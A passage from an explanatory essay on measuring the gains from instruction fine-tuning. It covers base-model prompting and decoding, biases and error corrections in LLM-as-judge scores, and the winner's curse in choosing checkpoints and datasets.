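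These results show what a model can do without training on instructions, but such training still helps. The instruction-tuned models won most of the comparisons and were better at meeting detailed requirements. The InFoBench benchmark splits each instruction into separate requirements and measures the share that an answer meets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 36% before tuning, 69% after training on answers alone and 77% after training on instruction-answer pairs, this time with the Alpaca data. One instruction required keywords in brackets after each exam question, separated by semicolons, but the model trained on answers alone put them before the question and used commas.

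### Examples in the prompt

Prompting can achieve much of what fine-tuning does. URIAL, a method from Lin and colleagues, gives a base model a description of a helpful assistant and three example questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The answers are deliberately written to engage with the question first, use numbered points where helpful, and end with a short summary.

GPT-4 then scored the outputs from 1 to 5:

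| Version of Llama-2-7B | Helpfulness | Factuality | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, instruction in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 87 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 200 |
| Official chat model | 4.10 | 4.26 | 247 |

URIAL scored much higher than plain examples on factuality, although its examples don't supply the facts needed to answer the test questions. URIAL's fuller answers may have included more correct information that the base model already had. They were also more than twice as long and better presented, which could have raised the judge's scores.

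Lin and colleagues argue that tuning mainly changes style. They ran the chat model's answers through the base model and found that the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens that differed most were often words such as "However" and "Thank". Hewitt and colleagues object that a change that affects few tokens isn't necessarily simple. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the other 5% may still be very hard. Hewitt and colleagues give better evidence that the change is simple, because they wrote it down as three rules.

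The start of the answer matters most, because a base model can usually continue an answer once it has started responding to the instruction. In *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the examples from the prompt after the model had written ten tokens. Against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, Llama-2-7B won 24.7% of comparisons with no examples, 42.5% with examples throughout and 42.1% with examples for only the first ten tokens. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 43.3%, 62.0% and 62.8%.

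These win rates also show how much a base model's score depends on the test. Liu and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B, prompted without examples, won 11.7% of comparisons against GPT-4, while Hewitt and colleagues report that it won only 2.4% against a tuned model of its own size. The choice of opponent can't explain this gap, because GPT-4 is the stronger opponent and should have lowered the win rate. The gap probably comes from differences in the prompt's layout or in the judge.

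In an early version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues used the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 to test whether the examples must contain the right answers. They scored the model on the first turn of MT-Bench.

| Examples in the prompt | Three examples | Six examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 5.35 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 1.74 |
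| Same answers, each moved to the next question | 5.04 | 1.80 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 5.97 |

Without any examples, the model scored 2.93. Three examples with wrong answers in a suitable style raised its score by 3.3 points, and using the right answers added only 0.75 more. With six examples, mismatched answers lowered the score far more, presumably because the model picked up the pattern and answered a different question too. The lowest possible score is 1, so the judge, GPT-4, rated most of those outputs as bad. Mismatched examples can thus make a base model's answers irrelevant, even though it may not need to be taught to give relevant ones.

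### Decoding settings

Decoding is the procedure that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. The temperature controls how random this choice is. Temperature 0 always selects the most probable token, and higher temperatures select less probable tokens more often. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens already in the text, much like the rule against repetition.

In the final version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues report that the base Mistral-7B-v0.2, at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples. Adding URIAL's three examples raised the score only to 7.00, and the official instruction-tuned model scored 8.06. The large difference between 6.61 and the earlier 2.93 probably comes from the decoding settings.

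The apparent gain from tuning therefore depends on how the researcher runs the base model:

| How the base model ran | Its score | Gain from tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, early version of the paper | 2.93 | 5.13 |
| No examples, temperature 0 and repetition penalty | 6.61 | 1.45 |
| The same settings with URIAL | 7.00 | 1.06 |
| URIAL and one further example | 7.52 | 0.54 |

The last row somewhat overstates the base model's performance, because the researchers tried 100 candidates for the additional example and kept the one that gave the model the best MT-Bench score, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the same example lowered the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 8.2% to 7.5%.

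Zhao and colleagues also varied the temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, with and without the repetition penalty. The base model's scores were sensitive to these settings, whether or not the prompt included URIAL, while the instruction-tuned model's scores stayed steady under random sampling. This would be expected if a base model gives several continuations of an instruction a substantial probability. The most probable continuation may be an answer, but a random draw can start another question instead, and the rest of the text then follows from that start.

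The base Mistral model scores respectably on MT-Bench but does poorly against a strong model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, its win rate was only 2.9% with no examples, 12.0% with one, and 13.8% with fifty.

### Follow-up questions and harder tasks

The gap between base and instruction-tuned models is larger on the second turn of MT-Bench, which is a follow-up to the first. Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, compared with 8.29 and 7.42 for the instruction-tuned version. The base version of GPT-4 fell from 7.96 to 5.04, while the tuned version scored about 9 on both turns.

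Part of this gap again comes from format, since URIAL's examples contain no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.43. Labelling the single-turn and two-turn examples separately raised it to 6.71. Fine-tuning on more single-turn examples improved the second-turn score, but adding more of them to the prompt lowered it.

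The results by subject suggest that some official tuning also adds ability. Averaged over both turns, tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score by 1.0 point in the humanities, from 8.90 to 9.90, but by 2.45 in mathematics, from 2.60 to 5.05. If the base model had struggled only with conversations, the gains should have been more even across subjects, although the humanities score had little room to rise. Tuning raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's mathematics score by only 0.05. These differences are rough because each subject has only ten questions, but they are consistent with the idea that tuning may change the format of one model's answers and give another model new skill.

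### Whether better form is a real gain

One reply to these findings is that users need a model that stops after answering, keeps to the expected format and works under ordinary settings. A model that correctly names Jane Austen and then produces two pages of quiz questions is a poor assistant, and the students in the study by An and colleagues marked such outputs down. Few users would set a repetition penalty or write a thousand-token prompt to fix them. A judge that scores the tuned model far higher correctly identifies the more useful model.

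The reply holds for usefulness as deployed, meaning the quality of the answers people get when a model runs as it normally does. Ability is what a model can do under suitable conditions, including a good prompt and good decoding settings. In the Mistral example, 5.13 points is a reasonable estimate of the improvement for someone who would otherwise have used the badly configured base model. It greatly overstates the change in ability, for which 1.06 points is a better estimate. Even 1.06 may be too high, because a better prompt might get better answers from the base model.

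Hewitt and colleagues warn that, after deployment, a model tuned for one narrow task may behave like a general chatbot when a user asks for something else. Its developers may not have intended this, so they should test the model as they would test a chatbot.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

Comparing a base model with a tuned one assumes that the base model hasn't had instruction training, which is increasingly untrue. Many developers now end pretraining with a stage called mid-training, in which the model still predicts the next token but on a smaller, selected set of data. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models' reasoning, treats this stage as part of pretraining, so a model that has been through it can still be called "base".

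*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include high-quality instruction data in mid-training. One is LongCat-Flash-Thinking (September 2025), whose developers list instruction following among its aims. The survey cites earlier work in which even a small share of such data significantly improved a model's handling of complex instructions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that, for coding, models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next go through mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of AI agents at work.

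Instruction data in pretraining should raise the base model's score and so shrink the measured gain from fine-tuning. In an invented example, two equally good tuned models each win 50% against the same opponent. One came from a base model that won 3%, and the other from a base model that had already seen instructions and won 20%. The gains are 47 and 30 points, but the first model's fine-tuning wasn't necessarily better, because part of the second model's instruction training happened during pretraining and isn't included in its gain.

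The size of this effect is uncertain, because direct comparisons of judge scores with and without such data are hard to find. Newer base models don't always seem to start with higher scores. Llama-3.1-8B had a 3.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 without examples, almost the same as Mistral-7B-v0.2. Hidden instruction data also doesn't seem necessary for the results on response tuning, since OLMo-7B, whose developers didn't knowingly include any, gained as much as Llama-2-7B.

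An and colleagues argue that their base models can't have seen much text in the chat template used for the tests, or they would have answered better. The models may still have seen instructions in some other layout. If so, changing the template could raise a base model's score sharply, and a researcher who tried only one template would mistake the template's effect for a gain from fine-tuning.

A base model's results may also be a poor guide to how it will do after tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports that measurements on base models, such as how well they predict held-out text, didn't reliably forecast their results after tuning. The paper instead compares candidates after giving each the same fine-tuning. This shows which base model is the better starting point, but not how much the fine-tuning itself contributed.

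## What a rise in the judge's score shows about fine-tuning

A judge passes most good answers and some bad ones. Its pass rate can therefore rise because a model gives more good answers, or because the judge passes more of the model's bad ones. Let *s* be the share of a model's answers that are good, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge passes a share Se of the good answers and a share 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate *q* is

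q = s × Se + (1 − s) × (1 − Sp)

The fine-tuning gain is the change in *s*, but the researcher only observes the change in *q*.

### When the judge makes the same errors on both models

If Se and Sp are the same for the base model and the tuned model, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

q_tuned − q_base = (Se + Sp − 1) × (s_tuned − s_base)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, and it equals P_c in the leniency model of Thakur and colleagues. For Llama-2-70B it was 0.66 on trivia questions, so that judge would report a true gain of 10 points as 6.6. A judge with J between 0 and 1 understates the gain but gets its sign right.

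Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates weak models and underrates strong ones, which shrinks the measured gain. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the pass rate is too high for models with less than 75% good answers and too low for models with more. A model with 20% good answers gets a pass rate of 42%, and one with 90% gets 84%.

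### When tuning changes the judge's errors

If the judge's errors differ between the two models, the observed gain has two more terms:

observed gain = J_base × true gain + (Se_tuned − Se_base) × s_tuned + (Sp_base − Sp_tuned) × (1 − s_tuned)

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) derives this formula for software teams that compare a new version of a product with the old one. The first term is the true gain, shrunk as before. The other two come entirely from the judge. The last term is positive if the judge passes more wrong answers because tuning has made them more fluent. For example, a base model might respond to the *Pride and Prejudice* question with a list of other quiz questions, which the judge fails. After tuning, it might name Charlotte Brontë in a fluent sentence, which the judge passes, so the pass rate rises even though the answer is still wrong.

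In this invented example, tuning has not changed the share of good answers at all:

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers (*s*) | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Good answers that pass, as a share of all answers | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Bad answers that pass, as a share of all answers | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Observed pass rate (*q*) | 32% | 46% |

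The judge's score rises by 14 points even though there is no actual gain. Testing on more questions would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Solving the pass-rate equation for *s* gives a correction:

s = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the base model, the corrected rate is (0.32 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90, or 30%. For the tuned model, it is (0.46 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.70, also 30%, so the correction removes the false gain.

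But the correction needs a separate specificity for each model. A researcher who measured specificity on a mixture of both models' answers would get 0.85. The corrected scores would then be about 21% for the base model and 39% for the tuned one, a false gain of 17.5 points, up from 14 before the correction. With the pooled figure, the correction assumes the judge is equally strict with both models, so it subtracts the same amount from both scores and then enlarges the 14-point difference by dividing it by a J of 0.80.

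The judge's errors can also hide a real gain. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and the new version raises the share of good answers by 2 points to 65%. If the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for the new version, the measured score falls by 0.25 points. This could happen to a tuned model with a harmless habit that the judge marks down.

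### Whether better models make more convincing mistakes

The false gain in the invented example depends on the judge passing more of the tuned model's bad answers. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether judges pass more of the bad answers from better systems. Li used 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix real software problems. All 35 used the same simple agent program with different models or settings. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol read each problem and the proposed code change, then judged whether the change solved it. Li calculated each judge's errors for each agent by comparing its verdicts with the results of the benchmark's own tests, which were treated as correct.

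The judges passed many faulty changes. For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini passed about 66% of them and GPT-6 Sol passed 40%. The rate varied widely between agents, from 2% to 69% for GPT-6 Sol. Comparing agents that had failed at the same problems, Li found that judges were more likely to pass the failures of agents with higher true success rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.82 over the three judges. They passed failures by the better half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the other half.

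The judges also passed more of the correct changes from better agents, but that effect was smaller, so overall they were worse at telling correct changes from incorrect ones when the agent was better. The same pattern appeared in eight agents built on another program, OpenHands, with an average correlation of 0.94.

Li describes this as an association and doesn't claim that greater ability causes the judge's errors. The agents wrote code, and most differed from each other in more than fine-tuning. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the judge's error rates are the same for two models when one is much better than the other.

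A judge's errors also depend on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each language model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. If fine-tuning makes a model more accurate than its judge, the measured gain may therefore be smaller than the real one.

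### Base and chat models on trivia questions

The trivia test by Thakur and colleagues included four base models and their instruction-tuned ("chat") versions. People marked every answer, so the judges' estimates of the effect of tuning can be checked against human marks. According to the human markers, tuning made all four models worse at trivia. Llama-2-7B, for example, fell from 62.5% to 56.0%. The table shows the loss from base to chat model in percentage points.

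| Scored by | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.5 | 16.25 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.0 | 12.5 | 9.5 | 13.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.25 | 11.5 | 10.75 | 11.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.75 | 5.75 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.75 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 14.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.25 | 46.0 | 22.75 | 28.25 |

(The paper's appendix gives a few of the underlying scores twice, with different values. In one place GPT-4 Turbo's score for the Llama-2-13B base model is 71.5 and in another it is 75.0, which would make the loss 16 points instead of 12.5.)

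If each judge made errors at the same rates on base and chat models, the loss in its scores would equal the human-judged loss, which averages 11.3 points, multiplied by the judge's J. GPT-4 Turbo's J is 0.87, which predicts a loss of 9.8 points, and the loss in its scores was 10.3. For Llama-2-70B, the predicted loss is 7.5 points and the loss in its scores was 6.5. The predictions are close enough that equal error rates are a fair description of the judges.

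The description fails for the weakest judges. Llama-3-8B has a J of 0.63, which predicts a loss of 7.1 points, but the loss in its scores was only 3.8. Its verdicts on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B show why. It passed about 83% of the answers from each, although people passed 72.75% of the base model's and only 56.5% of the chat model's. Even if it passed every good answer, it must also have passed at least 60% of the chat model's bad answers and at least 39% of the base model's.

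Gemma-2B made the opposite mistake. Its J of 0.38 predicts an average loss of 4.3 points, but its scores showed a loss of 29.6 points. It gave the Llama-2-7B chat model 58.5%, close to the human score of 56.0%, but gave the base model 79.75%, well above the human score of 62.5%. A judge can therefore score the tuned model almost correctly and still measure a change more than three times as large as the change in the human scores.

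None of these judges' scores showed a gain, so they would rarely have misled a researcher who only wanted to know the direction of the change. But the conditions were favourable because the judges had reference answers and the models were supposed to answer in a few words, which leaves little room for fluency to affect the verdict.

### Why the chat models scored lower

Part of the apparent loss depends on how strictly answers are scored. When a program required an exact match with a reference answer, the Llama-2-13B chat model scored 0.25% and its base model scored 56%, because chat models tend to add words around the answer. Human judges accepted wordy answers and still found a loss, so wordiness can't fully explain it.

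Thakur and colleagues considered two other explanations for why the chat models did worse than the base models. The prompt might have suited the base models better, or the chat models might have lost some knowledge during tuning. To decide between these, they sorted the mistakes of Llama-2-70B and its chat version by type. On about 14% of the questions only the base model was right, and on 2.5% only the chat model was, which accounts for the chat model's loss of 11.5 points. The chat model's extra mistakes were mostly wrong names. When asked which British artist made *The First Real Target*, the base model correctly answered Peter Blake and the chat model answered Patrick Caulfield. The chat model gave no more unusable or otherwise wrong answers than the base model did. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the loss is at least partly due to "unlearning".

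The base and chat models received different prompts, which leaves room for doubt. Both prompts included the same five example questions with answers. The base models' prompt had nothing else before the real question, so it looked like a page from a quiz book. The chat models' prompt also told them that they were part of a benchmark and asked for an answer in only a few words. An unfamiliar layout or a request for a short answer might make a model less likely to recall the right name without making its answer unusable, so the wrong names don't rule out the first explanation. Giving each model the other's prompt would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report such a test. Even the human scores therefore compare two combinations of model and prompt.

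The result also concerns only short factual answers. Instruction-tuned models easily beat their base models on open-ended instructions, and both findings can be true of the same model.

### Correct rankings and wrong differences

A judge can put models in nearly the right order while giving all of them the wrong scores. In the trivia test, Mistral-7B as a judge scored the nine models between 5 and 18 points too high, but its ranking correlated 0.98 with the human ranking. A program that only checked whether a reference answer appeared in the response scored them 10 to 22 points too low, and its correlation was 0.99. Llama-3-70B agreed with people much more often on individual answers, yet its ranking correlation was lower, at 0.93.

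The judge ranks the models in the same order as humans do as long as its errors are similar for all models, or smaller than the gaps between them. The human scores in this test ranged from 56% to 91.5%, which left large gaps between many of the models. A fine-tuning study usually compares two models, often with only a small gap between them, and any difference between the judge's errors on the two becomes part of the measured gap.

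The judges' rankings of Li's 35 coding agents agreed well with the tests, with Kendall correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 (1 would be the same order). Li also chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, such as the same agent program with Claude Opus 4 and then Claude Opus 4.5. Half of the true differences between these versions were under 5 points, but the judges' estimates were off by 3.8 points on average and by 11.6 at worst.

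One pair compared an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a newer version of the agent program using that model's successor at a high-effort setting. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to +4.4. GPT-5 mini's scores showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's a gain of 9.6, both statistically significant. Three judges and 20 pairs gave 60 such comparisons, and in eight of them the judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests could not confirm. Some of those improvements may be real, since the tests' estimate was positive in six of the eight.

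High overall accuracy in the judge also doesn't establish that a rise in its score reflects a real gain from fine-tuning. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under prompts that pressured them to different degrees. The scorer's overall F1, a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, though with 48 responses per prompt this variation could be due to chance.

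Stronger evidence came from 300 matched cases. The scorer measured a 9.3-point increase in the rate of unsupported claims when the prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge, compared with a neutral prompt. A second language model, which Crayton used as the reference, measured an increase of 2.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The test shows that two scorers can disagree about a difference despite high overall agreement, but it can't show which one is right because Crayton had no human labels.

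Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that judges tend to disagree with human votes on the same comparisons as each other, and that a majority of five judges did no better than the best single judge. It also cites a 2026 analysis of 1,460 chatbot comparisons by the team behind the Arena website. When all twelve judges there preferred the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

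### Win rates against a weak base model

Researchers can also compare a tuned model directly with its base model and report the win rate, but a weak base model leaves little room to measure further improvement. In the test by Hewitt and colleagues, an untuned Llama-2-7B won 2.4% of comparisons with its tuned version. The tuned version therefore won about 98%, and a better tuned model could have gained at most about two more points.

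The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins into ratings, shows how the scale flattens out. It gives each model a strength, and the probability of a win depends on the difference *d* between the two strengths:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Take two tuned models with strengths 3 and 4, and a base model with strength 0. These numbers are invented.

| Opponent | Win rate of the weaker tuned model | Win rate of the stronger tuned model | Gap |
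|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (strength 0) | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 points |
| Third model (strength 3) | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |

The difference in strength is the same in both rows. The gap and the random variation are both smaller near 100%, but the gap shrinks proportionally more. With 500 instructions, the gap is nearly eight times its standard error against the third model and less than three times against the base model.

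Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, confirmed the problem by trying 22 fixed opponents on Arena-Hard 2.0. The best and worst models made poor opponents because they beat or lost to nearly every other model, so the results showed little about how those other models compared. Changing the opponent affected the results about as much as changing the judge. They also calculated that benchmarks of the usual size are too small to separate models of similar strength reliably.

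*Language Model Council* (2024) reports the same difficulty in a trial run. An uncompetitive opponent inflated the other models' ratings and made the top models hard to tell apart. The researchers concluded that an opponent should win some comparisons and lose others, and they chose Qwen-1.5-32B.

A weak base model also makes the comparison a poor test of relevance. If the base model responds to a request for a tiramisu recipe by asking for a cake recipe, a tuned model can win with a good tiramisu recipe, but it might also win with a well-written history of Italian desserts. The tuned model may therefore reach a win rate near 100% by producing little more than text that looks like an answer.

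Using a better opponent solves the problem of scale but does not correct the judge's errors. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the pass-rate equation also applies to win rates, where *s* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the model.

### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

The correction in the invented example is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. To apply it to a judge, researchers have people mark a sample of answers, called a calibration set. They then estimate Se and Sp by comparing the judge's marks on those answers with the human marks.

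Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the pass rate and the calibration set. They tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction brought all six models' estimated win rates closer to the human ones, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Labels from people can also give an estimate without any judge, so the correction is only worthwhile if it is more precise. In the invented example, suppose that people label 100 good and 100 bad answers from each model and the judge marks an unlimited number. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues' paper, the corrected gain would be 0, give or take 9.4 points. If people instead marked 200 randomly chosen answers from each model and the researcher ignored the judge, the margin would be 9.0 points. The judge has saved nothing. (Finding 100 good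 answers would also take more than 300 labels, because only 30% of the answers are good.)

Real judges have a similar problem on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges improved on human labels alone for the Chatbot Arena comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judge's task was easier, GPT-4.1-mini did. Better judges may therefore make the correction more useful, but *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a 2025 proof that a judge no more accurate than the models it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

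The method's main strength is that the calibration set can have a different share of good answers from the test set. However, it assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that researchers use the same judge and prompt for both. But the judge's errors also depend on the answers, which fine-tuning changes.

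### Reusing labels from the base model

To save money, a researcher might label only the base model's answers and reuse the resulting sensitivity and specificity for every tuned version. In the invented example, applying the base model's specificity of 0.95 to the tuned model gives a corrected score of about 46% and raises the false gain from 14 points to 15.6.

Li tried this with the coding agents, using each old version's error rates to correct the new version's score. The average error in the estimated difference rose from 3.8 points to 19.5. The error rose for all three judges, including GPT-5 mini, where it went from 2.9 points to 21.8.

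The alternative, prediction-powered inference, uses a random sample of each model's own answers. People mark the sample and the judge marks everything:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The second part adjusts for a sample that is easier or harder than usual. Suppose the judge passes 46% of all the tuned model's answers but 50% of those in the sample, and people pass 33% of the sample. The sample seems to contain slightly too many good answers, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate falls to 33 + 0.6 × (46 − 50), or 30.6%. In a version called PPI++, the researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human marks. By contrast, the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimates are unstable when the judge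 is poor.

Fiedler compared these methods on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in points.

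| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared Se and Sp | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate Se and Sp | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8 with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 with Gemma 4 31B. In each case, the 95% interval excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant. Using separate error rates removed this false significance, but the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ favoured the right model but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points.

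Mathematics questions were easier for the judges, and the true difference between the two models was only 0.3 points. The raw scores and the shared correction still showed a significant lead for Qwen, while PPI++ came within about 1 point of the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. Using the same error rates for both models is risky when that difference is large, and the mathematics results show that it can also mislead when the difference is small.

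*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also finds prediction-powered methods more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for pass/fail verdicts. Researchers can also combine human labels with limits on how often the judge could plausibly pass good and bad answers, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes.

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the people who mark the sample also miss fluent mistakes, the corrected gain will contain their errors. The measured error rates also depend on the sample. When Crayton tested the same scorer on a sample with extra difficult cases, its F1 was 0.669 instead of 0.916. Such a sample helps find a judge's weaknesses but gives misleading error rates for the full test.

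Separate labels can remove most of the bias from a comparison, but the judge then adds little precision. Li simulated labelling both versions' results on the same 80 coding tasks and using the judge's verdicts on the rest. The confidence interval for the difference between versions was only 5% narrower than with the labels alone. Two versions of a system succeed and fail on many of the same tasks, so only the tasks where their results differ show which is better. A judge that estimates each version's score fairly well may still add little information about those tasks.

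## When the judge's score guides training or the choice of data

Researchers also use judge scores to decide, for example, which dataset to tune on, which answers to reward in training, or which checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) to keep. Each decision favours whatever the judge scores highly, including answers with faults the judge fails to detect. A model's score is therefore less trustworthy if the model was chosen for that score.

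### How picking the best score adds error

Suppose a researcher scores 16 checkpoints and keeps the best. Each score is the checkpoint's true quality plus some error, and the highest score probably has an error in its favour. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size, assuming that true quality and errors both follow normal distributions. It can be written as

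expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true quality and e is the standard deviation of the errors. The factor κ grows with the number of checkpoints, from about 1.03 for 4 checkpoints to 1.77 for 16.

If the standard deviation across checkpoints is 2 points for true quality and 3 points for measurement error, the top-scoring of 16 checkpoints will on average score 6.4 points above the mean, of which 2.0 are real and 4.4 are error. If the error is random, using four times as many test questions halves it to 1.5 points and cuts the overstatement to 1.6. But if the error arises because the judge is more lenient with some checkpoints than with others, neither adding questions nor rescoring the winner on new questions with the same judge reduces the overstatement.

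Hu and Tang measured the random part alone. They had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks with exact answers, such as school mathematics, so no judge was involved. The models kept a rewrite if it scored higher on a small set of questions, and the same set was used for every decision. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

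In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. When a program was picked at random, the model accepted it about 47% of the time, and it passed the problem's own tests 27% of the time. When the model's highest-rated program of the 16 was picked, the model accepted it about 88% of the time, but it passed the tests only 29% of the time.

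A judge's scores can show good overall agreement even if the judge is poor at choosing among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge with a moderate overall correlation of 0.47 on 5,000 prompts. When used to choose among answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. An overall correlation can come partly from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt.

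### LIMA against Alpaca-Longest

To compare two tuning datasets, researchers usually tune the same base model on each and have a judge compare the results. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, show that which dataset the judge favors can depend on the training settings. They tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA, whose examples people had selected for quality, and on Alpaca-Longest, the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca. They used 16 combinations of settings, with two values each for the learning rate, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the data). GPT-4o then compared the models' answers on three sets of instructions, one of them MT-Bench.

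Alpaca-Longest did better under at least five combinations of settings and LIMA under at least two, so a researcher who had tried only one combination could have reported either dataset as the better one.

The training settings could also matter a great deal when the data stayed the same. When two models were tuned on LIMA with different settings, one beat the other on 146 of 180 instructions, lost on 27 and tied on 7. Moon and colleagues list ten studies that tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 examples, seven of which used three epochs. In Moon and colleagues' own test, the best combinations of settings used 15 epochs, and three epochs did much worse. Some published comparisons may therefore have measured how well each dataset works when the model is trained too little.

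Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. By that comparison, Alpaca-Longest was arguably better, as its creators had reported. But picking the best of 16 settings by the judge's score tends to inflate that score (the winner's curse). The random part of the inflation should roughly cancel because both datasets get 16 attempts, but any bias towards one dataset's style would remain. Length could be a source of such bias, since Alpaca-Longest consists of examples chosen for their length. GPT-4o was close to neutral towards padded answers in Soumik's test, so length may not have decided the result, though a count of wins isn't enough to tell.

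### Predicting which data will help

Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, looked for simple measurements that identify useful training examples. They tested four:

- the length of the whole example
- the response ratio, which is the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt
- semantic density, which is higher when the answer contains rarer words
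- alignment, which is how close the prompt and answer are in meaning

They sorted the examples by each measurement into low, middle and high groups with about the same number of tokens, then tuned a separate model on each group. Doing this with two base models (Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN) took 48 training runs.

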